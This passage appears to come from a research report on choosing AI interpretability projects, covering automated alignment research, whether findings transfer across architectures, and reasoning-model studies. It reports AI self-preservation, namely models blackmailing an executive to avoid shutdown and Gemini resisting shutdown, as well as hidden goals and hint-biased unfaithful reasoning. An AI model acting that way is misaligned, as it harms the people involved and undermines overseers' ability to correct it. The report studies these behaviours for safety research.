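If their values add up, three broad projects are worth 12, compared with 10 for one specialist per theory. With the overlap, the broad projects are worth 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, which is less than the specialists. They are worth more than the specialists only if each broad project is worth more than about 82% of the one before. That seems optimistic for researchers who explore the same setting with similar tools and are likely to notice the same things, but it could happen in a large setting that nobody has studied yet.

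The table also shows why a researcher needs to know what others are doing. A researcher working alone does equally well by specialising in A or working broadly. Once there is an A-specialist, a second researcher adds 3.5 by specialising in B but only 3.2 by working broadly, because the broad work overlaps with the first researcher's if A matters. The third adds 2.5 either by specialising in C or by working broadly. So the field doesn't need a specialist for every theory, however unlikely, and a broad project may cover the remainder just as well. However, a team with a specialist for each theory gets 10 in every case, while a team with specialists in A and B and one broad project gets only 4 if C matters.

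Savage points out in his book that choosing between acts at random never has a higher expected value than choosing the best single act. A lone researcher who rolled a die to choose among A, B and C would expect 3.33 under each theory, less than the broad project's 4. The field can diversify in a way that no individual can, by dividing the theories among researchers. Three researchers who do this also average 3.33 each, but they get it for certain, while three broad projects would be worth only 2.33 each because they overlap.

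Researchers should therefore hedge within their own projects when they have no strong favourite among the theories and can't find out or influence what others will do. Three people who all specialise in A without talking to each other have an expected value of 7 and a 60% chance of producing nothing, while three who all work broadly are certain to get 7. When researchers can coordinate, or a funder or team leader can coordinate them, most of them should usually specialise in different theories. The exception is when a broad setting has so much left to find that additional projects hardly overlap.

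### Neglected settings and comparative advantage

An area is neglected when few people work on it relative to its importance. The overlap rule favors such areas because a second A-specialist adds 5 if A matters, while a fifth adds only 0.625. In December 2025, Google DeepMind considered the study of reasoning models "extremely neglected" and thought a researcher could have a large impact there much more easily than with SAEs.

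Researchers can't always tell how crowded an area is. Google DeepMind finds it fairly hard to tell whether too many people work on ambitious reverse-engineering. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full-time on pragmatic interpretability. Spread evenly over the DeepMind team's seven main settings, that would be four to nine people per setting, enough for some division of labour, but researchers don't spread out evenly. The DeepMind team warns that when a discovery goes viral, many others will have the same idea for a follow-up. This happened with emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. The team sees more of an advantage in studying phenomena that are niche or laborious to discover.

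An area may also be neglected for a good reason. The DeepMind team thinks that detecting deception in latent reasoning, where a model reasons in vectors instead of readable text, is extremely important. But the team finds the problem difficult to study productively because it is so unsure what future models of this kind will look like. It usually advises waiting when the available proxy tasks are this poor.

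Comparative advantage concerns what a researcher gives up by choosing one project over another. Suppose theory A has a 0.40 chance of mattering and theory B has a 0.35 chance. Someone inside an AI company would produce work worth 10 on either theory if it mattered. An outsider would produce work worth 5 on A, which requires unreleased training data, and 8 on B. If the insider takes A and the outsider takes B, their combined expected value is 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 8 = 6.8, compared with 5.5 if they swap. Although the insider is better at both, they should work on A because access to the data makes more of a difference there.

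Google DeepMind lists access to frontier models, their training data and lots of compute among its advantages, and considers them when choosing projects. It attributes part of the success of Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic to being among the first to look inside new frontier models and to having proprietary data, such as transcripts from reinforcement learning. With that access, exploration is quite likely to turn up something. A researcher who can use only public models has less reason to explore the same questions and more reason to choose problems on which simple methods work, since these need less compute and infrastructure.

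The DeepMind team also lists skills it expects many interpretability researchers to have, including working with activations, explaining one behaviour in depth and finding hypotheses that nobody had thought of. These skills might give a researcher an advantage even in a project that doesn't explain the model's internals. Steering Sonnet 4.5, for example, required knowing how to work with activations, although its main result was a better alignment test.

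### What to leave to AI researchers

If AI systems will soon do some kinds of research much more cheaply than people, the timing of a project matters as well as its topic. Suppose the A-specialist's result is worth 1 for each month developers can use it before dangerous systems arrive, and they can use it for ten months, for a total of 10. If AI systems would have found the same result three months later, the human project has added only 3.

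The most direct evidence about which work AI can take over comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten target failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and trained a small open model for about half an hour at a time, trying to improve its scores on three to five public benchmarks. The combined score was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even one benchmark. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen.

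For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy results, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues read the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods at a scale people can't match, and people refine what the agents find. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers received $150.

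In another experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that even the choice of method may not need an experienced researcher when a problem has good benchmarks. The result shows much less about interpretability, because these agents were looking for ways to train models rather than explain them. It also shows nothing about failures that nobody has learned to measure, because the agents would have no score to improve, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

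*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) focuses on fuzzy tasks, which are hard to measure because they lack clear criteria, unlike crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on the right answer. It argues that fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong, because people will then approve mistakes made by an AI doing research. Its examples include deciding what a result on today's models implies about a more advanced one, and steering a body of research, which requires judging whether individual directions are worth pursuing and whether the whole is broad enough. Choosing an interpretability problem under uncertainty about future models involves both tasks.

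AI agents may also be worse than human researchers at diversifying their research. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents that share weights and training data to produce more correlated research. The agents in the benchmark study did converge on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used training on preferences between answers. This did little visible harm, since broader exploration was not associated with better scores, and the agents sometimes changed approach when another worked better. But researchers can see on a benchmark within hours that a popular method is failing. Nobody will get such a quick score on which of several theories is right, so if every agent backs the same wrong one, the mistake may go unnoticed until it is too late to correct.

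A May 2026 post, *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, ranks whole fields and scores each one out of 5 for how easily someone can check its results and for how much AI companies stand to gain from automating it. Scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check, ranked first with 3 and 5 because other automated research depends on it. Mechanistic interpretability ranked second with 5 and 4, and agent foundations, which covers theoretical questions about goal-directed systems, ranked last with 1 and 1. The author, who was then moving into AI safety, calls the ranking an "educated guess" and says that new interpretability methods will probably need some human insight.

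The 5 for feedback makes sense for steering and for tuning existing methods, where a researcher can check the model's outputs. It is too high for much of the work in this report, such as finding out whether a model was scheming or confused. One commenter thought the hardest parts of alignment to automate were also the most important. Another expected all the fields to be automated at about the same time, because automating them requires a general ability to do exploratory research, not knowledge of any one field. If that is right, a researcher gains little by moving to a field with a lower score.

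Interpretability researchers could reasonably leave tuning probes and comparing known methods on established benchmarks to AI systems, unless someone needs the results soon. It makes more sense for people to find new failures and turn them into tests that agents can work on. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* gives another reason to do this early. It forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does, mainly because their feedback is clearer, and recommends that safety researchers build benchmarks and model organisms now. The forecast is based on about a week of thought and a highly uncertain model.

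Even preparation for automation may not stay useful for long. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* predicts that AI systems that match the best human researchers will make almost all of this preparation obsolete, but still argues that a head start of a few months or years is worth having. Google DeepMind likewise wants to invest now in agents that do interpretability, so that researchers can keep up if AI development accelerates. Most of the benefit of this work is the head start, so spending two years building a tool for next year's agents is probably a mistake.

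## When findings on today's models carry over to later ones

The case for exploring robustly useful settings assumes that today's most capable models resemble the first dangerous ones. The resemblance may be only partial, and which similarities matter depends on the project. It also matters whether a researcher hopes to reuse a finding or a technique, since a map of one model's circuits may be useless for its successor even if the technique that produced the map still works.

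### Five parts of resemblance

Repeating Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5 on a much more capable model in a few years would require at least five things to stay similar enough, and any of them could change without the others.

| Part | What has to stay similar | How it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Recognition of a test appears as a direction in the activations | The model spreads it over many steps of computation |
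| Training process | Recognising a test remains separate from behaving well | Training ties the two together, so that subtracting one damages the other |
| Capability | The model does not notice the steering | The model notices it and compensates |
| Behaviour studied | The model recognises tests in general | Sonnet 4.5 recognised only fictional scenarios, and the later model recognises realistic tests too |
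| Researcher's position | People can tell whether the steered model's actions are misaligned | The actions are too advanced for people to judge |

GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by current standards, shares a basic architecture with many frontier models but has almost none of their capabilities. A model organism with a hidden goal may behave like a dangerous model without having acquired its goal in the same way.

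The researcher's position is easy to forget because it isn't a property of the model. People who study a superhuman model won't be able to judge its outputs reliably. Google DeepMind suggests simulating this by forbidding researchers to look at the outputs of the model they are studying, though they may show them to a weaker model. For example, a researcher looking for a deliberate flaw in a strong model's code could use only the strong model's activations and the weaker model's comments. Afterwards the researcher could check the answer by reading the code, which nobody could do with code beyond human understanding.

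Under this rule, studying today's model resembles studying a superhuman one in only one respect. The model is no more capable than before, and it may not be trying to mislead anyone. The researcher also knows what flaws in ordinary code look like and can use that knowledge when training a probe. If the method fails under these conditions, the researcher learns that it needs human judgement of the outputs, but they learn less about superhuman models if it succeeds.

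### Facts, regularities, methods and skills

Research on refusal shows how different kinds of result might carry over to later models. If the central claim of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* is right, removing one direction from a model's activations will make it answer requests it would normally refuse.

The direction in a particular model is a fact about that model, because the same list of numbers will usually mean something else, or nothing, in a model whose activations are arranged differently. The claim that chat models have such a direction describes a general regularity, which researchers can test on any model whose activations they can edit. Comparing activations on two kinds of prompt to find a direction is a method, and Anthropic used a version of it for evaluation awareness. A researcher who has learned to check whether removing a direction also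 damages something else has a skill that could be useful with other methods.

Facts about SAE features are especially hard to carry over. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of code models, points out that each SAE's features are specific to one model and don't automatically correspond to another model's features. Before asking whether a deception feature does the same thing in a new model, a researcher has to find out which of the new model's features, if any, corresponds to it.

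Google DeepMind thinks interpretability's safety-relevant contributions have mostly been methods. It argues that when researchers study a model very different from future systems, most of what they learn about that model isn't directly useful, but they do learn which methods are good for understanding models in general. The team counts Obeso and Ferrando's work with SAEs as one such contribution.

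The team presents this as a judgement from experience, and whether it holds depends on how far the studied model is from the dangerous one. The finding that conflicting instructions explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown was immediately relevant to anyone using Gemini or designing shutdown tests. If the first dangerous model is a slightly improved version of a current one, facts about the current one could matter a great deal. If the first dangerous model is several generations away, the team is probably right.

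Researchers who explain a safety-relevant behaviour mainly have to make non-trivial predictions from their explanation and test them. Those who claim to contribute a method have more to prove, because they have to compare it with simpler methods on a task that matters for safety. If the method is meant for future models, they also need evidence that it will still work when the model changes.

### Moving methods to recurrent networks

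Researchers have developed most interpretability methods on transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer's attention heads have direct access to all earlier tokens. A recurrent network instead compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size state, which it updates with each new token. In 2024, two newer recurrent networks, Mamba and RWKV, performed about as well as transformers of the same size, which suggested that future models might not be transformers. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested whether three findings about transformers also held for these networks.

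Paulo and colleagues first tried steering on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct. To make each vector, they averaged the difference in activations between multiple-choice answers that showed the behaviour and answers that didn't. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, the largest change in the probability of an answer showing the behaviour was 0.15, for survival instinct. In BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, it was 0.2, for hallucination. So steering carried over to Mamba with a somewhat smaller effect, but it did almost nothing to several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Both figures are best cases, because they come from the layer with the largest effect at each steering strength. Someone who had to choose a layer in advance would probably get smaller effects.

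Researchers could also steer recurrent networks in a new way, by changing the compressed state. This worked on its own, but combining it with ordinary steering increased the effect only slightly.

The second finding was about the tuned lens, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The lens learns a simple transformation for each layer that turns the activations into something close to the model's final prediction. In the recurrent networks, as in transformers, these predictions improved steadily with depth. But in Mamba's earliest layers, the lens mostly returned the input tokens, because Mamba uses the same matrix to read tokens in and write predictions out. A researcher who didn't know this could think the result showed how the model reasons, when it came from a detail of the design.

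The third test comes closest to a safety problem. Paulo and colleagues trained Mamba and BTLM to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They trained probes to detect the correct answer on easy questions with Alice, then tested the probes on hard questions with Bob. This imitates part of the situation researchers would face with a superhuman model, since they might be able to check only its answers to easy questions.

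They scored the probes on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Averaged over eleven tasks, a probe based on the difference between mean activations scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. These averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Science questions | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Squaring numbers | 0.52 | 0.54 |
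| Modular addition | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The probe failed on the same two kinds of arithmetic in both models. The Mamba model may not have known the answers for modular addition, since it scored only 0.59 on the hard questions with Alice, where it was supposed to be truthful. But the model scored 0.77 on squaring, so the probe failed on a task the model could at least partly do. A researcher who saw only the average would conclude that the probe carries over to another architecture and would not learn that it could fail completely on the next task.

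These methods probably moved so easily because they depend on few details of the architecture. The tuned lens relies mainly on each layer adding an update to a running total of activations, as happens in Mamba, RWKV and modern transformers. Paulo and colleagues did not test methods for finding circuits, which depend much more on a model's particular components.

### Where methods have failed to carry over

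Since then, researchers have also adapted knowledge editing and evaluations of circuit analysis to other architectures. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, reports that this work has had varying success.

Circuit-finding has run into trouble even within the transformer family. Many current models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each activation to a few of many small networks, called experts. To test a circuit, researchers often replace one activation and watch how the output changes. In a mixture-of-experts model, the replacement may also change which experts later layers select, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the activation from the effect of the new experts. Some of these models have 256 or more experts in a layer, so there are also far more possible circuits to search.

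Many interpretability experiments treat the next token as a sign of what a model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. Diffusion language models may have no single next token to study, because they fill in tokens at several positions at once and refine the response step by step.

Methods can also fail when only the inputs change. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors and monitors can work well on the kind of input they were developed on and much worse on other kinds. They add that these failures can go unnoticed, because a steering vector that has stopped working doesn't produce an error. This is a serious problem for work on evaluation awareness in particular. If a future model still behaves perfectly after steering, either it is aligned or the steering has failed, and the developer needs an independent way to tell which.

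### Do different models share features and circuits?

Facts and regularities are more likely to carry over if separately trained models end up alike inside. The hypothesis that they do is called universality, and Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of it. The weak version holds that models arrive at similar algorithms but may encode them differently, while the strong version holds that the internal representations themselves converge. They find better support for the weak version, and warn that if it alone is true, even a complete understanding of one model might not generalise to others.

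The choice of research problems depends heavily on how universal features are across models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) quotes a 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues on this point. If universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in every model. If it were mostly false, they would have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year", but models have kept changing since the essay was published.

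Trott argues that researchers first need to say in what respect two components are the same. Two attention heads could perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, form at the same point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or correspond to similar regions among the model's weights. Any of these similarities can hold without the rest.

Trott tested timing and position on an easy case, heads that attend to the token immediately before the current one. The test used four sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models for research, ranging from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions, trained on the same data from different random starting points. The heads consistently began to form after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and slightly earlier in larger models. Their position was less consistent. In the smallest model,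 they tended to appear in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others.

So the timing of these heads carried over to other models in the family, but the layer that contains them might change even with just a new random initialization. The test only measured where the heads directed attention, not what they contributed to the model's predictions, and Trott regards it as something like a minimum that interpretability ought to be able to achieve.

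Larger models are harder to compare. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 models from eight families and compared the models' activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score from 0 to 1. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Among the 14 smaller models, average similarity was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode problems in similar ways but reason about them differently.

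Usama and Chang's own controls make this conclusion doubtful. Untrained models with random parameters had a similarity of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. A high score can therefore come from the architecture alone and doesn't show that models have learned the same thing. Usama and Chang also trained a probe to predict one model's correct answers and applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. The study is stronger evidence that similarity scores can mislead than that models share reasoning. Barez and colleagues say that most of the evidence for strong universality comes from scores of this general kind, and that recent work has found those results fragile.

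Direct comparisons of circuits show partial overlap. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for modular arithmetic were 52% to 82% similar in structure across the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, but cautions against calling them universal on this evidence. Arithmetic is also a favourable case, because the study found more compact circuits for tasks with clean mathematical rules than for natural-language tasks. A circuit for deception, if one exists, would probably be more like the circuits for natural-language tasks.

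A circuit may not even carry over to another version of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants, drawn from tasks that included arithmetic and sequence completion. In 43 pairs, the circuit from each variant also accounted for the model's behaviour on the other. In 86 pairs this worked in only one direction, and in 7 it worked in neither. Before looking for the same circuit in a later model, a researcher should therefore check that it explains the current model's behaviour on several versions of the task, not just one.

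Researchers could avoid much of this difficulty by analysing every new model from scratch, especially if AI agents did the work. Trott replies that to make sense of all the results, they would still need a theory of which models are alike. That seems right, but with repeated analysis it would matter much less whether a particular circuit carried over from one model to the next. The method would still have to work on each new model, which is another reason to think Google DeepMind is right to prioritise methods over facts.

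### The dispute over toy models and model organisms

Google DeepMind holds research on toy models, tiny language models and purpose-built model organisms to a higher standard than research on frontier models, because researchers can too easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It still thinks some of this research can be great.

The results on attention heads and circuits support this caution about particular facts. If the position of a very simple head can change with the random initialization, a researcher who maps GPT-2 Small in detail should not expect the map to fit a frontier model. Some behaviours also cannot appear in a model that small.

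Model organisms are a harder case, because they can show the behaviour that matters. Google DeepMind prefers model organisms with one specific safety-relevant property to attempts to build a general stand-in for a misaligned future model and study a wide range of behaviours in it. The risk is that a deliberately installed property leaves different traces from one that arose in ordinary training.

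Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. These researchers had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were the suspicious ones used to install the goal. Google DeepMind points out that some of the successful solutions therefore amounted to a "fancy semantic search". The DeepMind team still thinks the work produced real insights, but finds it very unclear whether such a search would work on a model that had acquired a hidden goal naturally.

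Controlled cases with known answers are valuable because researchers studying a frontier model often can't tell whether their explanation is right. Barez and colleagues describe a version of this problem for methods that replace part of a model with a more interpretable network, as SAEs do. The replacement may produce the same output by a different mechanism, so failing to find a deception circuit in it doesn't show that the original model has none. They suggest toy models with known mechanisms and synthetic tasks with known circuits as possible benchmarks. A researcher using these benchmarks can count what a method missed.

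Controlled cases also allow comparisons that nobody can make on frontier models. Trott could separate the effect of size from the effect of the random start only because someone had trained small models nine times and saved them at many points during training. Few developers would do this with a model that is very expensive to train, and outsiders rarely see intermediate versions of existing frontier models.

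The evidence a researcher needs depends on what they hope to carry over. A controlled case is a sensible first test for a new method. A lie detector that fails on a model with an obvious, deliberately installed lie is probably not worth more work, while one that succeeds is worth trying on a more natural example. A higher standard seems justified for a finding about a mechanism, since the researcher needs some reason to think that the same mechanism exists in models that matter.

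### If advanced AI is not a language model

Someone could accept all these distinctions and still object that the first dangerous AI may be fundamentally different from a language model, in which case several of the similarities could be missing at once. Google DeepMind replies that this objection would count against nearly all empirical safety work, but concedes that someone with this view might reasonably prefer more foundational research on deep learning. However, it thinks that it is also hard to work out which foundational findings will transfer, and that much of what interpretability researchers already do doesn't transfer well. It suggests favouring topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures, such as superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

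Models may also change a lot and still be language models. For example, OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth. The DeepMind team expects the field to move eventually to latent reasoning, which would leave a model's task much the same but remove the readable text that many current methods depend on.

Some alignment researchers want interpretability tools that would keep working through changes in architecture, training and even the concepts a model uses, without much new work each time. One approach would be to prove that a wide range of systems must develop certain recognisable structures, such as a search process or a model of the world. Researchers would then have to connect those structures reliably to things people understand, and show that no dangerous reasoning could bypass them.

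Such a theorem would offer protection that no experiment on current models can, because it would cover designs that don't exist yet. It would still apply only to systems that satisfied its assumptions, and someone would have to check that a real model did. Pursuing such theorems is also a poor plan for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years, unless they can be proved much sooner than now seems likely.

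Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, was more optimistic about experiments, arguing in 2022 that empirical findings often generalise far. The experiments on Mamba and RWKV support him for simple methods, since steering and probes worked on a quite different architecture with few changes. The evidence on circuits is less encouraging. All these experiments tested whether findings carry over between text-predicting models whose answers people could check. None tested what happens when a model becomes much more capable than the researchers studying it.

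## Reasoning models as a test of the strategy

Reasoning models look like an easy case for the strategy of picking a robustly useful setting. Google DeepMind thinks that most of the interesting behaviour in frontier models involves reasoning, so it is easy to argue that reasoning models resemble future models. Explaining a model's reasoning could also help under at least three of the team's four theories of change. It is less clear that researchers can find good proxy tasks for reasoning models, because most interpretability tools don't work well on a long chain of thought.

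Latent reasoning is a doubtful case. Google DeepMind expects future models to use it because a vector can hold much more information than a token, but the team can't tell which of today's examples of latent reasoning resemble those models.

### Why tools for a single forward pass struggle

Google DeepMind gives the example of a model solving a maths problem. The model spends 50 sentences on an approach that doesn't work, then writes "Wait, I'm not too sure about that". After five sentences of checking, it rejects the approach and switches to another, which leads to the correct answer after 40 sentences. It then checks its work for 15 sentences, repeats the answer and gives it to the user.

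The last forward pass is a poor place to look for the circuit that produced the answer, because it probably just copied the answer from the chain of thought. The answer appears there twice, and the model may have relied on the first occurrence or only on the one after the check. The first occurrence may in turn have come from the last two sentences of working before it. But the hard part may have been choosing the second approach, finding the mistake in the first, or stopping to say "Wait", and a researcher would need to study a different forward pass in each case.

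Studying the whole chain at once is also difficult, partly because of sampling. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the system then picks one at random. Many interpretability tools use gradients, which estimate how much a tiny change in one number would change the output. Gradients can't pass through the choice of token, because a tiny change in the activations usually leaves the chosen token the same and otherwise switches it to a different one.

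Editing the chain causes another problem. If a researcher changes one sentence and keeps the rest, the model has to continue from text it would probably never have written. If the model rewrites everything after the edit, the new chain may be too different to compare easily with the old one.

Finally, a chain of thought allows far more sequential steps of computation than a single forward pass. A model with 50 layers can do about 100 steps in one pass. Each new token goes back in at the first layer, so a chain of 1,000 tokens allows about 100,000. Some tools trace an output back through the layers assuming that a later layer can't affect an earlier one. In a chain of thought it can, because layer 30 may help choose a token that layer 1 reads in the next pass.

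Google DeepMind doesn't know how to satisfactorily reverse-engineer the computation in its example, but it still considers the area highly tractable, largely because of three projects it supervised.

### Finding the sentences that matter

One of these projects, *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025), measured how much each sentence in a chain of thought affects the final answer. It studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model that learned to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek R1. It used ten maths problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

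To measure the importance of a sentence Sᵢ, they resampled the chain as follows:

1. Keep everything before Sᵢ, let the model write the rest 100 times, and record the final answers.
2. Keep Sᵢ as well, let the model write the rest 100 times, and record the final answers.
3. From the first set, use only the chains in which the new sentence Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ.
4. Compare the two distributions of answers.

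The formula is

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)],

where A′ is the final answer without the sentence, A is the answer with it, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. For example, suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model gets the right one 80% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it. Using natural logarithms, the importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

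Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt were more important than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, ranked calculations highest. A calculation changes what the model would answer at that moment, but an earlier plan may have made the calculation inevitable.

One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculates 20, from five digits of four bits each. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model starts to convert the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the right answer rises sharply. Forcing the model to answer right after this sentence does not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

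Bogdan and colleagues also found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. In a separate test, they blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 chains, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention measures direct effects and resampling also captures indirect ones. Still, the correlation is too low for a researcher to simply use one method in place of the other.

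In Google DeepMind's maths example, resampling could show whether "Wait" or the choice of a second approach did more to produce the right answer. The researcher would then know which forward pass to study first, though resampling would not explain what made the model write "Wait".

### Does self-preservation cause blackmail?

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to a safety question. In a well-known test, a model with access to a company's emails learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmail him and write sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" in their chains of thought. A reader would naturally conclude that these models blackmail him in order to survive.

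The researchers took 20 chains that led to blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, and resampled 100 times at each sentence. A model will often write the same idea again later if a researcher removes it once. They therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed away, and called the number of interventions needed the idea's resilience. They then used a stricter measure of importance, which counts only the chains where the idea never returns:

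importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)].

Statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four interventions. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. With two possible outcomes, a sentence has an importance of roughly 0.002 if removing it changes the blackmail rate from 50% to 53%. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail were more important. This conclusion depends on the stricter measure, because the original measure showed little difference between kinds of sentence.

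Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are closer to rationalisations than causes. They call this a null finding and don't claim to have settled whether current models try to preserve themselves. A model could have such a motive without writing it down, and the emails about the shutdown stay in the prompt even when the researchers remove text from the chain of thought. A weaker motive remains possible, as with Gemini's resistance to shutdown.

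The researchers also tested whether writing a replacement for a sentence reveals what the original does. Sentences written by hand or copied from other chains of thought had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. When the researchers instead resampled until the model itself wrote a sentence with the desired meaning, the rate fell by up to 100% for some targets. The model changed its plan immediately after a similar share of resampled and handwritten sentences (67.4% and 64.7%), but it seems to have ignored or overwritten many of the handwritten ones later. Earlier studies that relied on handwritten edits may therefore have underestimated how much the chain of thought matters.

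Resampling can reveal influences that the model never mentions. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answered 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. The researchers selected chains that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied increasingly long portions of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The rate of hinted answers usually rose gradually, so the hint had biased many small steps rather than one. With a hint, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often. Deception that works through many small biases would be hard to catch by looking for a single lie in the chain.

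Resampling a chain of thought takes a lot of compute. For a chain of 144 sentences, resampling 100 times at each sentence requires 14,400 continuations, before any repeated interventions. The method is therefore suitable for investigating an incident afterwards but not for monitoring a model while it works.

### What reasoning training adds

The third project compared reasoning models with the base models they came from. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested whether a base model can already, for example, check a result or abandon a bad approach, and needs further training mainly to learn when to do so.

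The researchers trained a small SAE on a reasoning model's activations to sort its sentences into kinds of reasoning step, and found that 10 to 20 kinds were usually enough. For each kind, they made a steering vector that caused the base model to take such a step. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the solution while the reasoning model processes the same text and determines which vector to add and when. Neither model's parameters change. They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the hybrid recovered.

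The October 2025 version reported that the hybrid recovered up to 91% of the gap while steering only 12% of tokens. A revised version from 2026, with nine pairs of models, gives a more complicated picture. These are some of its results on MATH500, a set of maths problems:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Reasoning model's accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
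| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 82.7% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Imitation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |

Across three sets of maths problems, the hybrid recovered on average about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 8% for the four trained to imitate a stronger model. The title's claim therefore seems to hold mainly for reinforcement learning. Imitation may teach a model new ways to reason, although Venhoff and colleagues note that their steering vectors might have failed to capture what these models learned.

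The revision also shows that the percentage of a gap recovered can be misleading. In the first version, the hybrid for R1-Distill-32B recovered 81.8% of the gap on a set of school-level problems, but the gap was only 2.2 percentage points. In the revised version, the base model scored much lower on the same set, so the gap was about 28 points, and the hybrid recovered 31.8% of it.

The researchers tested whether the hybrid succeeds only because a better model helps it at every token. They used two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, for which the full hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap. When the kind of step was chosen at random, the hybrid recovered 20% to 28%. When random directions replaced the steering vectors, it did worse than the base model. So the vectors do matter, but the hybrid still relies on the reasoning model for its timing.

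*Thought Anchors* and the experiment with hints both used a model trained by imitation. Such models are small and convenient, but a researcher who wants to learn about a frontier model trained by reinforcement learning should also check the finding on a model trained that way.

All three projects had a task with a measurable outcome: a change in the final answer, the rate of blackmail or a gap in accuracy. Reasoning models therefore meet all four conditions for a robustly useful setting, even though nobody can yet explain a whole chain of thought.

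### Attempts to interpret latent reasoning

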